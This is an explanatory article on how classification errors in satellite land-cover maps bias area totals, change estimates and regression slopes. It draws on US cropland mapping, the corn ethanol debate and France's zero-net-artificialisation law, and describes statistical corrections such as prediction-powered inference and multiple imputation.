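Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a map shows 10% of a region as built-up. Of the sampled points in that class, 90% are truly built-up, and so are 2% of the points in the rest. The estimate is

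0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.108, or 10.8%

The map classifies 97.2% of its pixels correctly but understates the built-up area by 7%. False built-up pixels add 1.0 percentage point to the built-up share of the region, while missed buildings subtract 1.8. The missed share is larger because land mapped as not built-up covers nine-tenths of the region, and 2% of that land is actually built-up.

The estimate comes from a sample, so it needs a confidence interval. If W is a class's share of the region, p the share of its sampled points that are truly the target, and n the number of points, then

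standard error = √(sum over classes of W² × p × (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1))

With 200 points in the built-up class and 800 in the rest, this is

√(0.10² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 199 + 0.90² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 799) ≈ 0.0049

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 9.8% to 11.8%. That range includes the map's 10%, so 1,000 points are too few to show that the map is wrong. Four times as many points would narrow the interval to between 10.3% and 11.3%. Around four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from land that the map shows as not built-up, so adding points there would reduce it most.

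The map still halves the width of the interval. Without it, 1,000 points scattered at random would give an interval of about 1.9 percentage points either side. But the correction depends on accurate labels. If testers mistook 1% of the unbuilt points for buildings, they would add about 0.9 percentage points to the estimate, more than the whole correction in this example.

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the pixel count and adds the average difference between truth and map at randomly sampled points. In the invented region, 1,000 such points would typically include 18 missed built-up points and 10 false ones. Adding the difference of 8 in 1,000, or 0.8 percentage points, again gives 10.8%. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) compares this method with pixel counting, stratified sampling and ground observations alone. One test simulates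 the maize area of Iowa in 2022 with a deliberately degraded map, to see how noise and bias affect each estimate. Another uses real maps and reference points for tree-cover change in the Brazilian Amazon between 2000 and 2015. The paper concludes from the simulation that analysts need to correct for bias before they total an area from a map.

### False change between two maps

Errors do more damage when an analyst subtracts one map from another. Imagine a region where no land changes for a year, and two yearly maps that each label 97% of pixels correctly as cropland or other land. If the errors in the two maps are independent, a pixel appears to change whenever exactly one of its labels is wrong:

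0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.058

Even if no land changes, the maps show about 5.8% of the region changing, half of it into cropland and half out of it. In a region of 10,000 square kilometres, that is 582 square kilometres of false conversion. If 0.5% of the land really changes, the maps show about 6.3% changing, and only one in thirteen of the pixels flagged as changed is correct.

If both maps make errors at the same rates, false gains and losses roughly cancel, so the net change can be about right while the gross figures are badly wrong. An analyst who reports only the gains would wrongly report 2.9% of the region as new cropland. If the second map is better than the first at finding cropland, even the net figure shows growth that never happened.

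Errors in real maps are seldom independent. A model may misclassify the same shaded field edge every year, and repeated errors cancel when one year's map is subtracted from the other's. If the same 3% of pixels were wrong in the same way in both years, the comparison would show no false change. The 5.8% therefore illustrates the possible scale of false change and is not a figure to subtract from real results. Several successive maps showing a field as grass, followed by several showing it as maize, are much better evidence of change than a single switch.

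To estimate change properly, testers sample it directly. They draw points from the land that the maps show as changed and from the land they show as stable, then examine images from both dates at each point. Rare changes need large samples because a single changed point in the stable land can shift the estimate considerably. In the invented region, stable land covers 93.7% of the area, so if testers draw 500 points there and find that one has changed, that point adds 0.19 percentage points to an estimate that would otherwise be 0.47%.

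### How the United States counts its crops

The Cropland Data Layer is a yearly map of crops across the continental United States. The National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), makes the map and also publishes the country's official crop acreages, so the agency is in a good position to compare a map with a survey.

USDA NASS's *Cropland Data Layers* describes the mapping method. Staff combine images from the American Landsat and European Sentinel-2 satellites into one cloud-free picture for every ten days of the growing season. A random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, then assigns each 10-metre pixel to one of more than 100 classes. The crop labels for training come from farmers in federal programmes, who report what they plant in each field to the Farm Service Agency. Labels for everything else come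 from the US Geological Survey's National Land Cover Database, another satellite-based map.

NASS acknowledges that the farmers' reports are not a true probability sample and lean towards subsidized crops. The test data come from the same two sources, so the non-farm classes score well when they match the other map, even where that map is wrong. For the crop classes, overall accuracy was 81.6% in 2023, 77.5% in 2024 and 75.4% in 2025. Part of the decline may be due to a change in the test in 2024, when NASS began drawing test points in proportion to each state's size and share of cropland. Accuracy is usually higher for the major crops, whose recall NASS puts at 85% to 95%.

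The agency warns that pixel counts usually fall below the official estimates and describes its own county totals as raw numbers "needing bias correction". In an example from a USDA NASS presentation, farmers reported 220 acres of corn on a surveyed piece of land, but pixel counting gave 180, which is 18% too low.

For its own acreage estimates, NASS corrects the map with the June Area Survey, in which interviewers visit randomly chosen pieces of land, called segments, and ask farmers what they have planted. Analysts pair each segment's mapped acres with its reported acres and fit a straight line through the pairs. If x̄ and ȳ are the average mapped and reported acres in the surveyed segments, X̄ is the average mapped acreage over all segments in the state, and b is the slope of the line, then

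estimated acres per segment = ȳ + b × (X̄ − x̄)

In an invented example, farmers report an average of 200 acres of corn per segment, the map shows an average of 170 in the same segments, and the slope is 1.1. The map's statewide average is 180 acres per segment, which suggests that the surveyed segments have slightly less corn than average. The estimate is therefore 200 + 1.1 × (180 − 170) = 211 acres per segment, compared with 200 from the survey alone and 180 from the map alone.

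Boryan (2016), who headed the NASS section responsible, reported that this combination has lower error than the survey alone. Analysts remove outlying segments before they fit the line, which requires some care because a segment where the map fails badly is also evidence about the map. The board that sets the official acreages uses the corrected figures as supplementary estimates. The correction does not change the map that the public downloads, so anyone who counts its pixels gets the uncorrected area.

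Comparing years is even riskier, because the method keeps changing. In 2006, NASS replaced its survey-based training data with the farmers' reports. Until 2018, it left a 30-metre strip inside each field boundary out of the training data, and in 2019 it halved the strip, which noticeably increased the cropland mapped at field borders. In a square field of 16 hectares, the outer 15 metres make up 14% of the area, so a small difference at the edges can look like a lot of new farmland. In 2024, NASS switched to 10-metre pixels and a new type of model.

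Grassland is the weakest part of the map. NASS says that its grass and pasture classes have traditionally had "very low classification accuracy" and that their definitions varied between states and years. In 2014 it merged several of these classes and reissued the older maps. Grazed pasture, urban open space and farmland planted with grass under a conservation scheme are hard to tell apart in satellite images of this kind. For grassland research, NASS recommends the National Land Cover Database instead.

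### How much cropland did corn ethanol add?

These weaknesses matter in a long-running argument about the Renewable Fuel Standard, the federal rule that sets how much biofuel the country must use. Most of that biofuel is corn ethanol, so the rule may have led farmers to plough up grassland, which releases carbon from the soil.

Tyler Lark of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the rule had raised corn prices by 30% and the prices of other crops by 20%. They estimated that this expanded corn area by 2.8 million hectares (8.7%) and total cropland by 2.1 million hectares (2.4%) between 2008 and 2016. According to USDA's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022), when Lark's team applied its estimate of soil carbon losses to the Environmental Protection Agency's 2010 analysis, the estimated carbon intensity of corn ethanol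 went from 21.4% below that of gasoline to at least 24.3% above it.

An increase of 2.4% over eight years is smaller than the false change between two maps that are each 97% accurate, so nobody could have found it by subtracting raw maps. Lark's team instead combined economic models with land-use observations, and took its estimates of movement between cropland and pasture from the National Resources Inventory, a USDA survey that returns to fixed sample points. Map error is a concern mainly for the results that trace effects to individual fields. A field's carbon depends heavily on whether it had been under grass for twenty years or was cropland resting for two, and the Cropland Data Layer is weakest at telling these apart.

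Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022) argued in *Comments on "Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard"* that the study overestimated ethanol's emissions. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Taheripour et al* that these conclusions were unsupported and came from misreadings of the method. They maintained that the land changes they had identified were specifically conversions of pasture and of land in the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to keep fields out of production. If they are right, the increase in cropland can't be explained as ordinary cropland returning from a fallow year.

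The critics then pointed out that almost all of the study's regional estimates of movement between cropland and pasture were statistically insignificant, and that the team had built its later steps on them. This weakens any claim about a particular region, but it does not show that the national increase is zero, since many uncertain regional estimates can add up to a fairly precise total if their errors are independent. Anyone defending the national figure needs to publish the uncertainty interval for that total.

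The sides also differ over causes. The critics noted that Lark's team had described its results as the effect of demand for corn ethanol from any source, and argued that the study's title should not have blamed the fuel rule. *Comments on EPA Third Triennial Report of Biofuels and the Environment* (2023), from the ethanol industry's trade association Growth Energy, went further and cited reports that found "no demonstrated causal link".

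A better map would settle only some of this. According to USDA, most of the soil carbon loss in the study comes from reserve land that farmers brought back into crops and from cropland that they would otherwise have retired. Testers could check a sample of the reserve land against dated aerial photographs and the programme's own contracts. Fields that stayed in crops when they might have been retired look the same from above as any other cropped field, so that part of the estimate depends entirely on the economic model.

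### France's land-use map

In France, the dispute is over the *occupation du sol à grande échelle* (OCS GE), a map made by the national mapping institute, IGN. The state intends to use it as the legal measure for the 2021 climate law and its 2050 goal of *zéro artificialisation nette* (ZAN), or zero net artificialisation. "Artificialised" land is, roughly, land that people have built on, paved over or turned into the grounds of homes and businesses. "Net" means that planners may subtract restored land from new losses.

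IGN photographs a third of France's départements each year. A deep-learning model then assigns every 20-centimetre pixel to a type of land cover, and IGN publishes the result separately as CoSIA. IGN's *Suivi de l'occupation du sol (OCS GE)* (2025) describes how the institute makes the finished map by combining this prediction with other records, including farmers' declarations of their parcels, forest and topographic databases and land-tax files. Staff then inspect the photographs to improve the result. Each area in OCS GE has one of 14 classes of land cover and one of 20 classes of land use.

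IGN's *CoSIA Version 1.0* (2025) gives the model's recall and precision for each class, measured on a fifth of the hand-labelled images. The last column is recall divided by precision, the same ratio used for building counts.

| Class in the model's output | Recall | Precision | Mapped area ÷ true area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 92.0% | 91.4% | 1.01 |
| Sealed ground, such as roads and car parks | 87.7% | 84.7% | 1.04 |
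| Gravel, tracks and other compacted ground | 73.1% | 78.5% | 0.93 |
| Grass outside farming | 80.6% | 68.5% | 1.18 |
| Crops and meadows | 71.0% | 85.4% | 0.83 |
| Ploughed land | 70.1% | 61.9% | 1.13 |
| Greenhouses | 75.5% | 61.6% | 1.23 |
| Scrub | 55.9% | 58.1% | 0.96 |

The model maps buildings well, and its total building area is almost exactly right. Scrub is the class it maps worst pixel by pixel, but its total scrub area is only 4% too low because the errors offset each other. The model overstates the area of non-farm grass by 18% and understates that of crops and meadows by 17%, probably in part because it confuses the two. This could matter a great deal legally, because the law counts the lawn around a house, but not a meadow, as artificialised.

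These ratios apply to the model's raw output, not to OCS GE, where the farm declarations should catch many of the model's errors on meadows. IGN also cautions that the figures describe France as a whole, not any particular département. It lists errors that better training would not remove. Trees hide part of a car park or make a road appear broken into pieces, and airports and military bases are blurred in the source photographs, so the model cannot map them correctly.

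The map's minimum sizes also introduce a bias, by design. An IGN presentation (2025) gives them as 200 square metres for built-up areas, 500 for other surfaces inside the built-up zone and 2,500 outside it. For the legal thresholds, DREAL Pays de la Loire's *Réunion de clôture* (2024), from the state's regional environment office, lists 50 square metres for buildings, 2,500 for every other category and a width of 5 metres for roads and railways. A lone house of 120 square metres therefore meets the legal threshold but is too small for the map's.

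DataSud, a regional data platform in the south of France, gives the examples of a car park smaller than 2,500 square metres, which stays "not artificialised", and a small group of trees, which counts as artificialised because it is too small to be a separate area. Four isolated car parks of 2,000 square metres each would therefore add nothing to a commune's artificialised total, although they seal 0.8 hectares. If one of them grew to 2,600 square metres, the map would record 2,600 square metres of new artificialisation, although only 600 square metres of the tarmac would be new.

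The law is concerned with change over time, but the map has only two editions so far. The first dates from between 2016 and 2020, depending on the département, and the second from between 2019 and 2023. Insee, the national statistics office, decided to publish only the state of the land around 2021 and to wait for a third edition before analysing trends. Its figures show more than 20% of the Paris region as artificialised and under 4% of Corsica. Others have already compared editions, including the state's local office in Martinique, which reported that planted areas within the built-up zone grew by 1.3% between 2017 and 2022. A change that small could easily come from errors in the maps, and the office would need to check a sample of points at both dates to know.

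Local users can report errors in the second edition of IGN's map. IGN uses the reports it accepts to produce the third edition but doesn't revise the second. Each correction would then look like a change on the ground, so IGN will publish a layer of known errors in the second edition alongside the map of differences. By late 2025, according to IGN (2025), users had filed 22,699 reports, and it had kept about 20% of those on the first edition and 46% of those on the second. Many of the rejected reports concerned areas below the minimum size, or outlines instead of labels. The reports help to fix individual places, but they can't correct area totals, because people only report errors where they look.

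### The hectares that towns may build on

French law bases its limits on future building on the area of land already consumed. Le Tour-du-Parc's *Synthèse des principales évolutions en matière d'aménagement, d'urbanisme et de construction* (2026), a summary published by a Breton commune, describes the rules in force in August 2026. France must cut its consumption of natural, farm and forest land between 2021 and 2031 to at most half of the previous decade's level. Regional plans divide that limit among areas, and local plans, which decide where people may build, must comply. The first compliance deadline is 22 February 2027. Every commune with a local plan under way or approved by 22 August 2026 is entitled to at least one hectare, subject to conditions. AUDRR's *Veille juridique du ZAN* (2026), a legal briefing from the Reims planning agency, explains that projects of national or European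 importance draw on a separate allowance of 12,500 hectares.

OCS GE is not yet used to set these limits. Until 2031, the legal measure is land consumed, which local bodies often calculate from land-tax files. After that, the law moves to a stricter measure, net artificialisation, which the state measures with OCS GE. Towns will therefore have to change both their measure and their data source partway through their plans.

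No official definition of land consumption is precise enough to settle every case, so local bodies write their own. At IGN's 2025 webinar, speakers from Occitanie presented the rules that the Pyrénées-Orientales département uses. Legal motocross tracks count as consumed land, but illegal ones and wind turbines don't. Solar panels on the ground count for the decade to 2021, but for the present decade the rule is "it depends". PIGMA (2026), the regional data platform for Nouvelle-Aquitaine, noted that the region's land-use map records farm buildings and their grounds only above 1,000 square metres. Because of such differences, two official figures for the same commune can differ even if every pixel is classified correctly.

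From the start, mayors have contested how the state measures land. Batiactu's *Zéro artificialisation nette* (2023) reported that in October 2023 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled against one of the law's implementing decrees in a case brought by the national mayors' association. The law required the decree to set the scale at which officials measure artificialisation, but the decree had left that to a ministerial order. The replacement decree of November 2023 included the thresholds.

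The Senate, which represents local authorities, wants to abandon the new measure. Its "Trace" bill, adopted in March 2025, would drop the duty to halve land consumption by 2031. It would also keep counting consumed land after that date, according to Les Epl's *Nouveau virage pour la lutte contre l'artificialisation* (2025). The bill's sponsor, Jean-Baptiste Blanc, argues that local officials know the existing measure and can follow it almost in real time (L'Echo du Mardi, *Pour un nouveau pacte de sobriété foncière avec les élus locaux*). OCS GE gives them a new figure only every three years. But the existing measure ignores how well the soil still works, and the Senate text makes up for this only with an optional soil survey.

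The Senate has continued to press for looser rules. On 24 June 2026 it passed a government bill to simplify the rules for local authorities, and Batiweb's *ZAN et urbanisme* reports that the Senate's version also relaxes ZAN. FNH (2026), an environmental foundation that defends the targets, counted 342 amendments in 17 bills between August 2021 and June 2026 that would have changed how the law counts hectares or removed the 2031 deadline. Some would have left out whole sectors, such as energy or industry. None of these bills or amendments had replaced the 2021 framework by August 2026.

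Whichever measure is kept, a commune can't rely on the sampling methods that work for a region. In a commune of 1,500 hectares with the same map errors as the invented region at the start of this section, a sample of 1,000 points would give the built-up area to within about 15 hectares either way, while the law guarantees the commune one hectare for ten years. At that scale, somebody has to inspect each area the map shows as newly built and search the land it shows as unchanged for construction it missed.

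## Correcting statistical relationships estimated from a map

Planners also use maps to estimate effects, such as how much a new road or substation speeds up building nearby. They usually do this with a regression, which fits a line through data on many places:

y = a + b × x

Here y might be the number of new buildings in a village, and x might be 1 if the village got a substation and 0 if it did not. The slope b is the estimated effect. If y or x comes from a machine-made map, errors in the map change b. The previous section corrected total areas, which depend on the average error. Correcting a total this way doesn't correct the slope, because the slope depends on where the errors fall.

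### Three ways map errors distort an effect

Random error in the explanatory variable x flattens the line, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If V is the variance of the true values of x across places and E is the variance of the error, then

expected slope = b × V ÷ (V + E)

In an invented example, a grid operator compares peak demand with the roof area that a map shows in each village. Every extra 1,000 square metres of roof really adds 50 kilowatts, but the map's errors make some villages look bigger than they are and others smaller. This spreads the points out sideways without changing demand, so the fitted line is too flat. If the variance of true roof area (V) is 4 and the variance of the errors (E) is 1, the estimated slope is 50 × 4 ÷ 5 = 40 kilowatts per 1,000 square metres, and the operator would plan a fifth too little capacity for each new building. Random error in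 the demand figures doesn't flatten the line, although it makes the estimated slope less precise.

Error in one explanatory variable can also distort the estimated effect of another. In one simulation, *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* related forest cover in the United States to population and elevation, and added random noise to the population map. When the noise had 0.8 times the spread of the population figures, the estimated effect of population fell to about half its true size. The estimated effect of elevation became too large, although the elevation data had no errors.

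A different distortion occurs when predictions lie too close to the average, which is called mean-reverting error. Training favours small average errors, so where images are ambiguous a model does best by predicting a common value. Suppose the training data contain one village with a wealth score of 80 and thousands of similar-looking ones near 70. The model will predict something close to 70 for all of them. If the predictions follow

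prediction = m + k × true value

then an effect on the mapped outcome comes out as k × b. Suppose a road raises the built-up share of nearby villages by 10 percentage points and k is 0.7. The map will show a rise of 7 points. Maps that score well on accuracy can have this fault. The African wealth maps tested by Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2026) explained about three-quarters of the variation in surveyed wealth, yet their k averaged 0.79.

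The same is true of yes-or-no maps, where k is the share of places with the feature that the map finds, minus the share of places without it that the map wrongly marks. If a solar map finds 80% of the roofs with panels and wrongly marks 2% of the rest, k is 0.78, and a subsidy that puts panels on ten more roofs in every hundred appears on the map to have added them to only 7.8.

If the compressed variable is x instead of y, the slope can become too steep. With k at 0.7 and no other error, the map shrinks differences in x to 70% of their true size. The same change in y then appears over a shorter range of x, so the estimated slope is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, times the true slope.

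The third distortion comes from error that is correlated with the treatment, meaning the road, substation or subsidy under study:

estimated effect = b + covariance of x and the error ÷ variance of x

When x is either 0 or 1, the added term is the average error in treated places minus the average error in untreated places. The invented model described earlier finds 95% of metal-roofed buildings and 65% of thatched ones, so it counts 65 homes in a village of 100 thatched homes. If a new substation brings no new buildings but lets half the households afford metal roofs to replace their thatch, the count rises to 80, which looks like growth of 23%. The error can also hide real growth, for example when newcomers build small houses that the model misses.

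A randomised trial does not prevent this, because the treatment may change how a village looks from above even if choosing villages by lot made the two groups alike beforehand. In *Remote Control*, Gordon, Ayers and colleagues (2025) give the example of a trial of the effect of cash payments on deforestation. If recipients spend the money on irrigation, and the model mistakes their greener crops for trees, the payments will seem to have protected the forest.

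A map with a small average error can still distort the relationships estimated from it. When Gordon and colleagues trained an ordinary model to map forest in West Africa, its average error was close to zero. However, the model marked too much forest near roads and too little far from them, so any estimate of how roads affect forest would be wrong.

### How large the distortions are

Proctor, Carleton and Sum measured these distortions across many pairs of variables in a 2023 working paper, *Parameter Recovery Using Remotely Sensed Variables*. A journal accepted a revised version in 2026.

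The data cover 80,000 one-kilometre squares in the continental United States. Each square has a reference value and a satellite-based prediction for forest cover, population density, night-time light, household income, elevation and road length. The team added temperature and rainfall, using only accurate data for these, and paired the variables in both directions. It kept the 40 pairs in which the reference data showed a statistically significant relationship. For each pair, it ran one regression with reference data only, one with the prediction as x and one with the prediction as y, and repeated all this on 100 resampled datasets.

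| | Prediction used as x | Prediction used as y |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in the slope | 23% | 10% |
| Mean error in the slope | 69% | 37% |
| Slopes wrong by more than 25% | 49% | 29% |
| Median error after correction | 2% | 2% |
| Slopes wrong by more than 25% after correction | 6% | 6% |

More than three-quarters of the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals missed the slope estimated from the reference data, when only about 5% should have. The intervals were narrow because each regression used 28,000 squares and the usual formula treats every prediction as a true observation. The slopes still had the right sign in 99% of cases, but these were mostly strong relationships. The effect of a single policy may be weak enough for map error to reverse its sign.

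Error correlated with the other variable caused most of the distortion. Together with random noise, it accounted for 61% of the distortion when the prediction was x and 90% when it was y. In the 2023 version, the figure for y was 98%. The medians, the poor coverage and the results after correction are the same in both versions. The main change in the 2026 version is that the team re-analysed four published studies instead of one.

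One weakness is that the reference values for forest cover and night-time light also come from satellites, though better ones. Results were similar without those two variables.

### Multiple imputation

The correction in the table is multiple imputation, a method that statisticians developed for surveys in which some people don't answer. It treats the true values as missing data. The analyst needs a smaller set of places, the calibration sample, with both the prediction and the truth. If the mapped variable is x, the steps are:

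1. In the calibration sample, fit a line that predicts the true x from the mapped x and from y.
2. Use that line to fill in x everywhere else, adding random variation to reflect how uncertain the line is. Do this several times, to get several complete datasets.
3. Run the regression of interest on each dataset.
4. Average the slopes, and combine the variation within and between datasets:

total variance = W + (1 + 1 ÷ K) × B

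W is the average squared standard error from the K regressions, and B is the variance of their K slopes. Suppose five datasets give slopes of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, each with a standard error of 0.1. The combined slope is 2.0, W is 0.01 and B is 0.025. The total variance is 0.01 + (1 + 1/5) × 0.025 = 0.04, so the standard error is 0.2. An analyst who filled in the values only once would have reported a standard error of 0.1.

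With 12,000 calibration squares, the corrected 95% intervals for the 40 pairs contained the reference slope more than 90% of the time. With 180 squares, the median error rose to 13%, which was still better than no correction when the prediction was x but worse when it was y. Correcting y took roughly 500 squares to improve on no correction. When the calibration squares lay in separate blocks more than about 200 kilometres wide, correcting y made the results worse on average. With blocks about 1,600 kilometres wide, the corrected intervals for x were hardly better than the uncorrected ones.

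The four re-analysed studies show what this does to actual policy estimates.

| Effect | Reference data | Satellite data | After multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nitrogen-oxide programme on fine-particle pollution (µg/m³) | −1.03 | −0.52 | −0.82 |
| Brazil's blacklist of municipalities on deforestation (percentage points) | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| Electricity access on a wealth index in Uganda | none | 0.23 | 0.41 |
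| Fine-particle pollution on run-scoring in Indian cricket | none | 0.0041 | 0.0021 |

In Brazil, a policy against deforestation caused errors in the map used to evaluate it. The government's monitoring system, Prodes, does not record clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares. After the state blacklisted a municipality, landholders there cut more patches below that size to avoid detection, which made the policy look about a quarter more effective than it was. That estimate comes from comparing Prodes with MapBiomas, a finer satellite map that has errors of its own.

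The corrected estimates are also much less certain. For Brazil, the 95% interval runs from −1.18 to +0.34, so the corrected data alone do not show that the blacklist had any effect. For Uganda, the correction nearly doubles the estimated benefit of electricity, from 0.23 to 0.41, because the wealth map understated wealth in electrified communities. But the new interval, from 0.08 to 0.73, includes the old estimate, and there is no reference result to check the new one against. An electricity planner could reasonably conclude that 0.23 is more likely to be too low than too high, but should not treat 0.41 as settled in a cost-benefit calculation.

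### Prediction-powered inference

Multiple imputation relies on a statistical model of how predictions relate to the truth. Prediction-powered inference, which the previous section used to correct an area estimate, relies on random sampling instead. It measures the map's error on a random sample checked against the truth and subtracts that error from the map-based estimate.

In an invented example, a map shows solar panels on 20% of a region's one million parcels. Inspectors check 1,000 parcels chosen at random. The map shows panels on 210 of them, but the inspectors find panels on only 175. In this sample, the map has 45 false entries and 10 misses. It overstates the sample's share by 21.0% − 17.5% = 3.5 percentage points, so the corrected share for the region is 20.0% − 3.5 points = 16.5%.

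The standard error depends on how much the map's error varies from parcel to parcel. The error is one unit in 55 parcels and zero in the other 945, so

standard error = √((0.055 − 0.035²) ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0073

or about 0.7 percentage points. If the inspectors had ignored the map and reported their own 17.5%, the standard error would have been √(0.175 × 0.825 ÷ 1,000), or 1.2 points. Reaching 0.7 points by inspection alone would have taken nearly 2,700 parcels. The map helps because it covers every parcel. By chance, the check drew slightly too many parcels that the map marks as solar, 21% against 20% in the region, and the method adjusts for this.

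Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 checks, so mapping ten million parcels instead of one million with the same model would not make the estimate noticeably more precise.

Estimating a slope with this method requires three regressions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a planner wants to know how quickly building density falls with distance from a substation and has inspected 500 random squares.

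| Regression | Buildings per square kilometre, for each extra kilometre |
|---|---|
| Map data, all squares | −4.0 |
| Map data, the 500 checked squares | −4.4 |
| Inspection data, the same 500 squares | −3.1 |

In the checked squares the map makes the decline too steep by 1.3, so the corrected slope is −4.0 + 1.3 = −2.7. A refinement gives the map less influence if it is poor:

corrected slope = −3.1 + w × (−4.0 + 4.4)

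A weight w of 1 gives −2.7, and a weight of 0 gives the inspection result, −3.1. Software chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. To get a confidence interval, it redraws both the checked squares and the map data at random and recalculates the estimate, typically a few hundred to a few thousand times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

*Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* applied this correction to four questions. The two on American house prices and forest cover had reference data everywhere, so the true coefficients were known. Errors in the uncorrected coefficients ranged from −18.9% to +64.3%. All but one of the uncorrected intervals missed the true value, while all of the corrected intervals contained it.

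The gain over using the reference data alone varied widely. For estimating the effect of income on house prices, 500 checked places combined with the map were as informative as about 8,350 checked places alone, or 16.7 times as many. That figure is unusually favorable because the income data were already accurate and only the other variables came from a map. For road length, which did come from a map, the gain was 1.6 times. For estimating how deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon varies with distance from rivers, adding the map to 1,386 reference points was equivalent to having only a fifth more points. The map alone showed a clear relationship, but the corrected interval included zero.

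In another simulation, a population map explained 92% of the variation in true population but compressed the high values. Despite the map's high accuracy score, using it uncorrected nearly doubled the estimated link between population and forest cover.

Studies disagree on whether multiple imputation or prediction-powered inference is better. Proctor and colleagues found multiple imputation as good or better, especially when the mapped variable was x. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* notes that multiple imputation assumes a form for the errors, and reports that its 95% intervals held the true value less than 80% of the time in some of the 2023 experiments. In a third comparison, on roads and forest in West Africa, Gordon and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference recovered the true slope while multiple imputation removed only part of the error. The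 type of variable may explain some of the disagreement. Proctor and colleagues tested continuous variables and say their method needs modifying for categories, whereas forest was a yes-or-no label in the West African comparison. Lists of buildings and solar panels are also yes-or-no data, so an agency that can check a random sample should probably use prediction-powered inference for them.

The correction's guarantee depends on how the map was checked. If the maker trained the model on the checked places, the map will look more accurate there than elsewhere, and the confidence interval will be too narrow. If inspectors checked mainly places they could easily reach, the sample may not represent the region. An agency that knows each parcel's chance of selection can weight the parcels, as in a stratified sample. Otherwise, it may adjust the sample to match the region's average elevation, for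 example. In *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, Shirota (2026) shows that such an adjustment can restore the correct average but still leave the slope wrong, with an interval that doesn't reflect the remaining error. This problem is worst when errors cluster in space, as map errors usually do.

Map makers could remove much of this difficulty by publishing a random sample of reference points kept out of training and explaining how they drew it. The World Bank's *Improving satellite data for economists* supports this recommendation and notes that accuracy scores cannot replace the sample, because users need the individual points to correct their own regressions.

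### Corrections that need less new reference data

Sometimes nobody can collect new data to check a map against. Much of what researchers know about household wealth in Africa comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cost millions of dollars and depended on aid that the US government cut in 2025. Pettersson and colleagues therefore propose "one map, many trials", in which the mapmaker corrects a map once, using labelled data left over from building it, so that others can use it to evaluate any number of programmes.

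The simpler of their two corrections is linear calibration. The maker estimates k and m on labelled places held back from training and replaces each prediction with

(prediction − m) ÷ k

With k at 0.7, the road effect of 7 points goes back to 10. This assumes that the same k applies to poor and rich places alike. Their other correction, based on a formula named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, allows the adjustment to vary:

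corrected value = prediction − σ² × (slope of the log density of predictions at that point)

Here σ² is the variance of the model's errors, and the density measures how common each predicted value is. The formula moves each prediction away from the values where predictions are more common. Suppose the predictions form a bell curve with an average of 40 and a variance of 70, and σ² is 30. The formula then multiplies each prediction's distance from 40 by 1 + 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.43, so a village's prediction of 54 becomes 60.

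Pettersson and colleagues tested both methods on surveys of about 69,000 household clusters in 30 African countries. They compared districts that had received World Bank or Chinese aid projects with districts that had not, once using surveyed wealth and once using the map. On average, the two estimates differed by 0.69 points on a 100-point wealth index with the raw map, and by 0.57 after the Tweedie correction. Prediction-powered inference did worse, at 0.73, when it used a tenth of the new surveys as its check, but did better than the Tweedie correction when it had more. The Tweedie correction's improvement was modest, and the test was favourable because the team randomly split the same surveys into one part for building the map and another for testing it. A map built from 2015 surveys and used in 2026 may have a different k. Pettersson and colleagues write that bias can return after such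 shifts, when errors are much larger in some places than in others, or when σ is poorly estimated.

Both corrections assume that, among places with the same true value, the prediction doesn't depend on the treatment. If the map's error is correlated with the treatment, this assumption fails, and dividing by k enlarges the error. For example, if a road has no effect but the map wrongly adds 3 points along it, calibration with k at 0.7 gives an estimated effect of 4.3 points.

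In Proctor and colleagues' re-analysis of the American pollution programme, k was 0.43 and most of the distortion came from the pull toward the average. Dividing the satellite estimate of −0.52 by 0.43 gives about −1.2, which is 17% too large in magnitude instead of 50% too small. In the Brazilian study they re-analysed, nearly all the distortion came from landholders avoiding detection, so calibration could not have removed it.

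Another method combines two datasets that have no places in common. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) uses the example of payments to farmers who don't burn their crop stubble. A trial shows how the payments change the satellite images, and a separate survey shows how burning changes them. Combining the two gives the effect of the payments on burning. The method depends on burnt fields looking the same in both datasets. In simulations with forest data from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Brazil and Indonesia, Alsharif, Rambachan and colleagues (2026) found its estimates approximately unbiased, while some other methods had large errors despite using highly accurate predictions.

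Adversarial debiasing deals directly with error correlated with the treatment, by changing how the model is trained. Gordon and colleagues train two models together. One predicts the outcome, such as forest cover, and the other tries to work out from the first model's errors which places received the treatment. Training penalises the first model whenever the second succeeds. In the simplest version, the penalty is

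α × |sum over labelled places of (x − average x) × error|

which is zero when the errors are unrelated to the treatment. The analyst has to choose α. If it is too small the bias remains, and if it is too large the predictions become nearly random.

Unlike calibration, this method does not require the analyst to know why the errors are correlated with the treatment. It does require labelled places where the treatment is known, and a new model for every question, because a forest map suitable for studying roads may be unsuitable for studying land rights. It also works only when the mapped variable is the outcome. In the West African comparison, both this method and prediction-powered inference recovered the true slope, and this method was slightly more precise. Prediction-powered inference did better in a simulation where the images contained no information about the source of the error.

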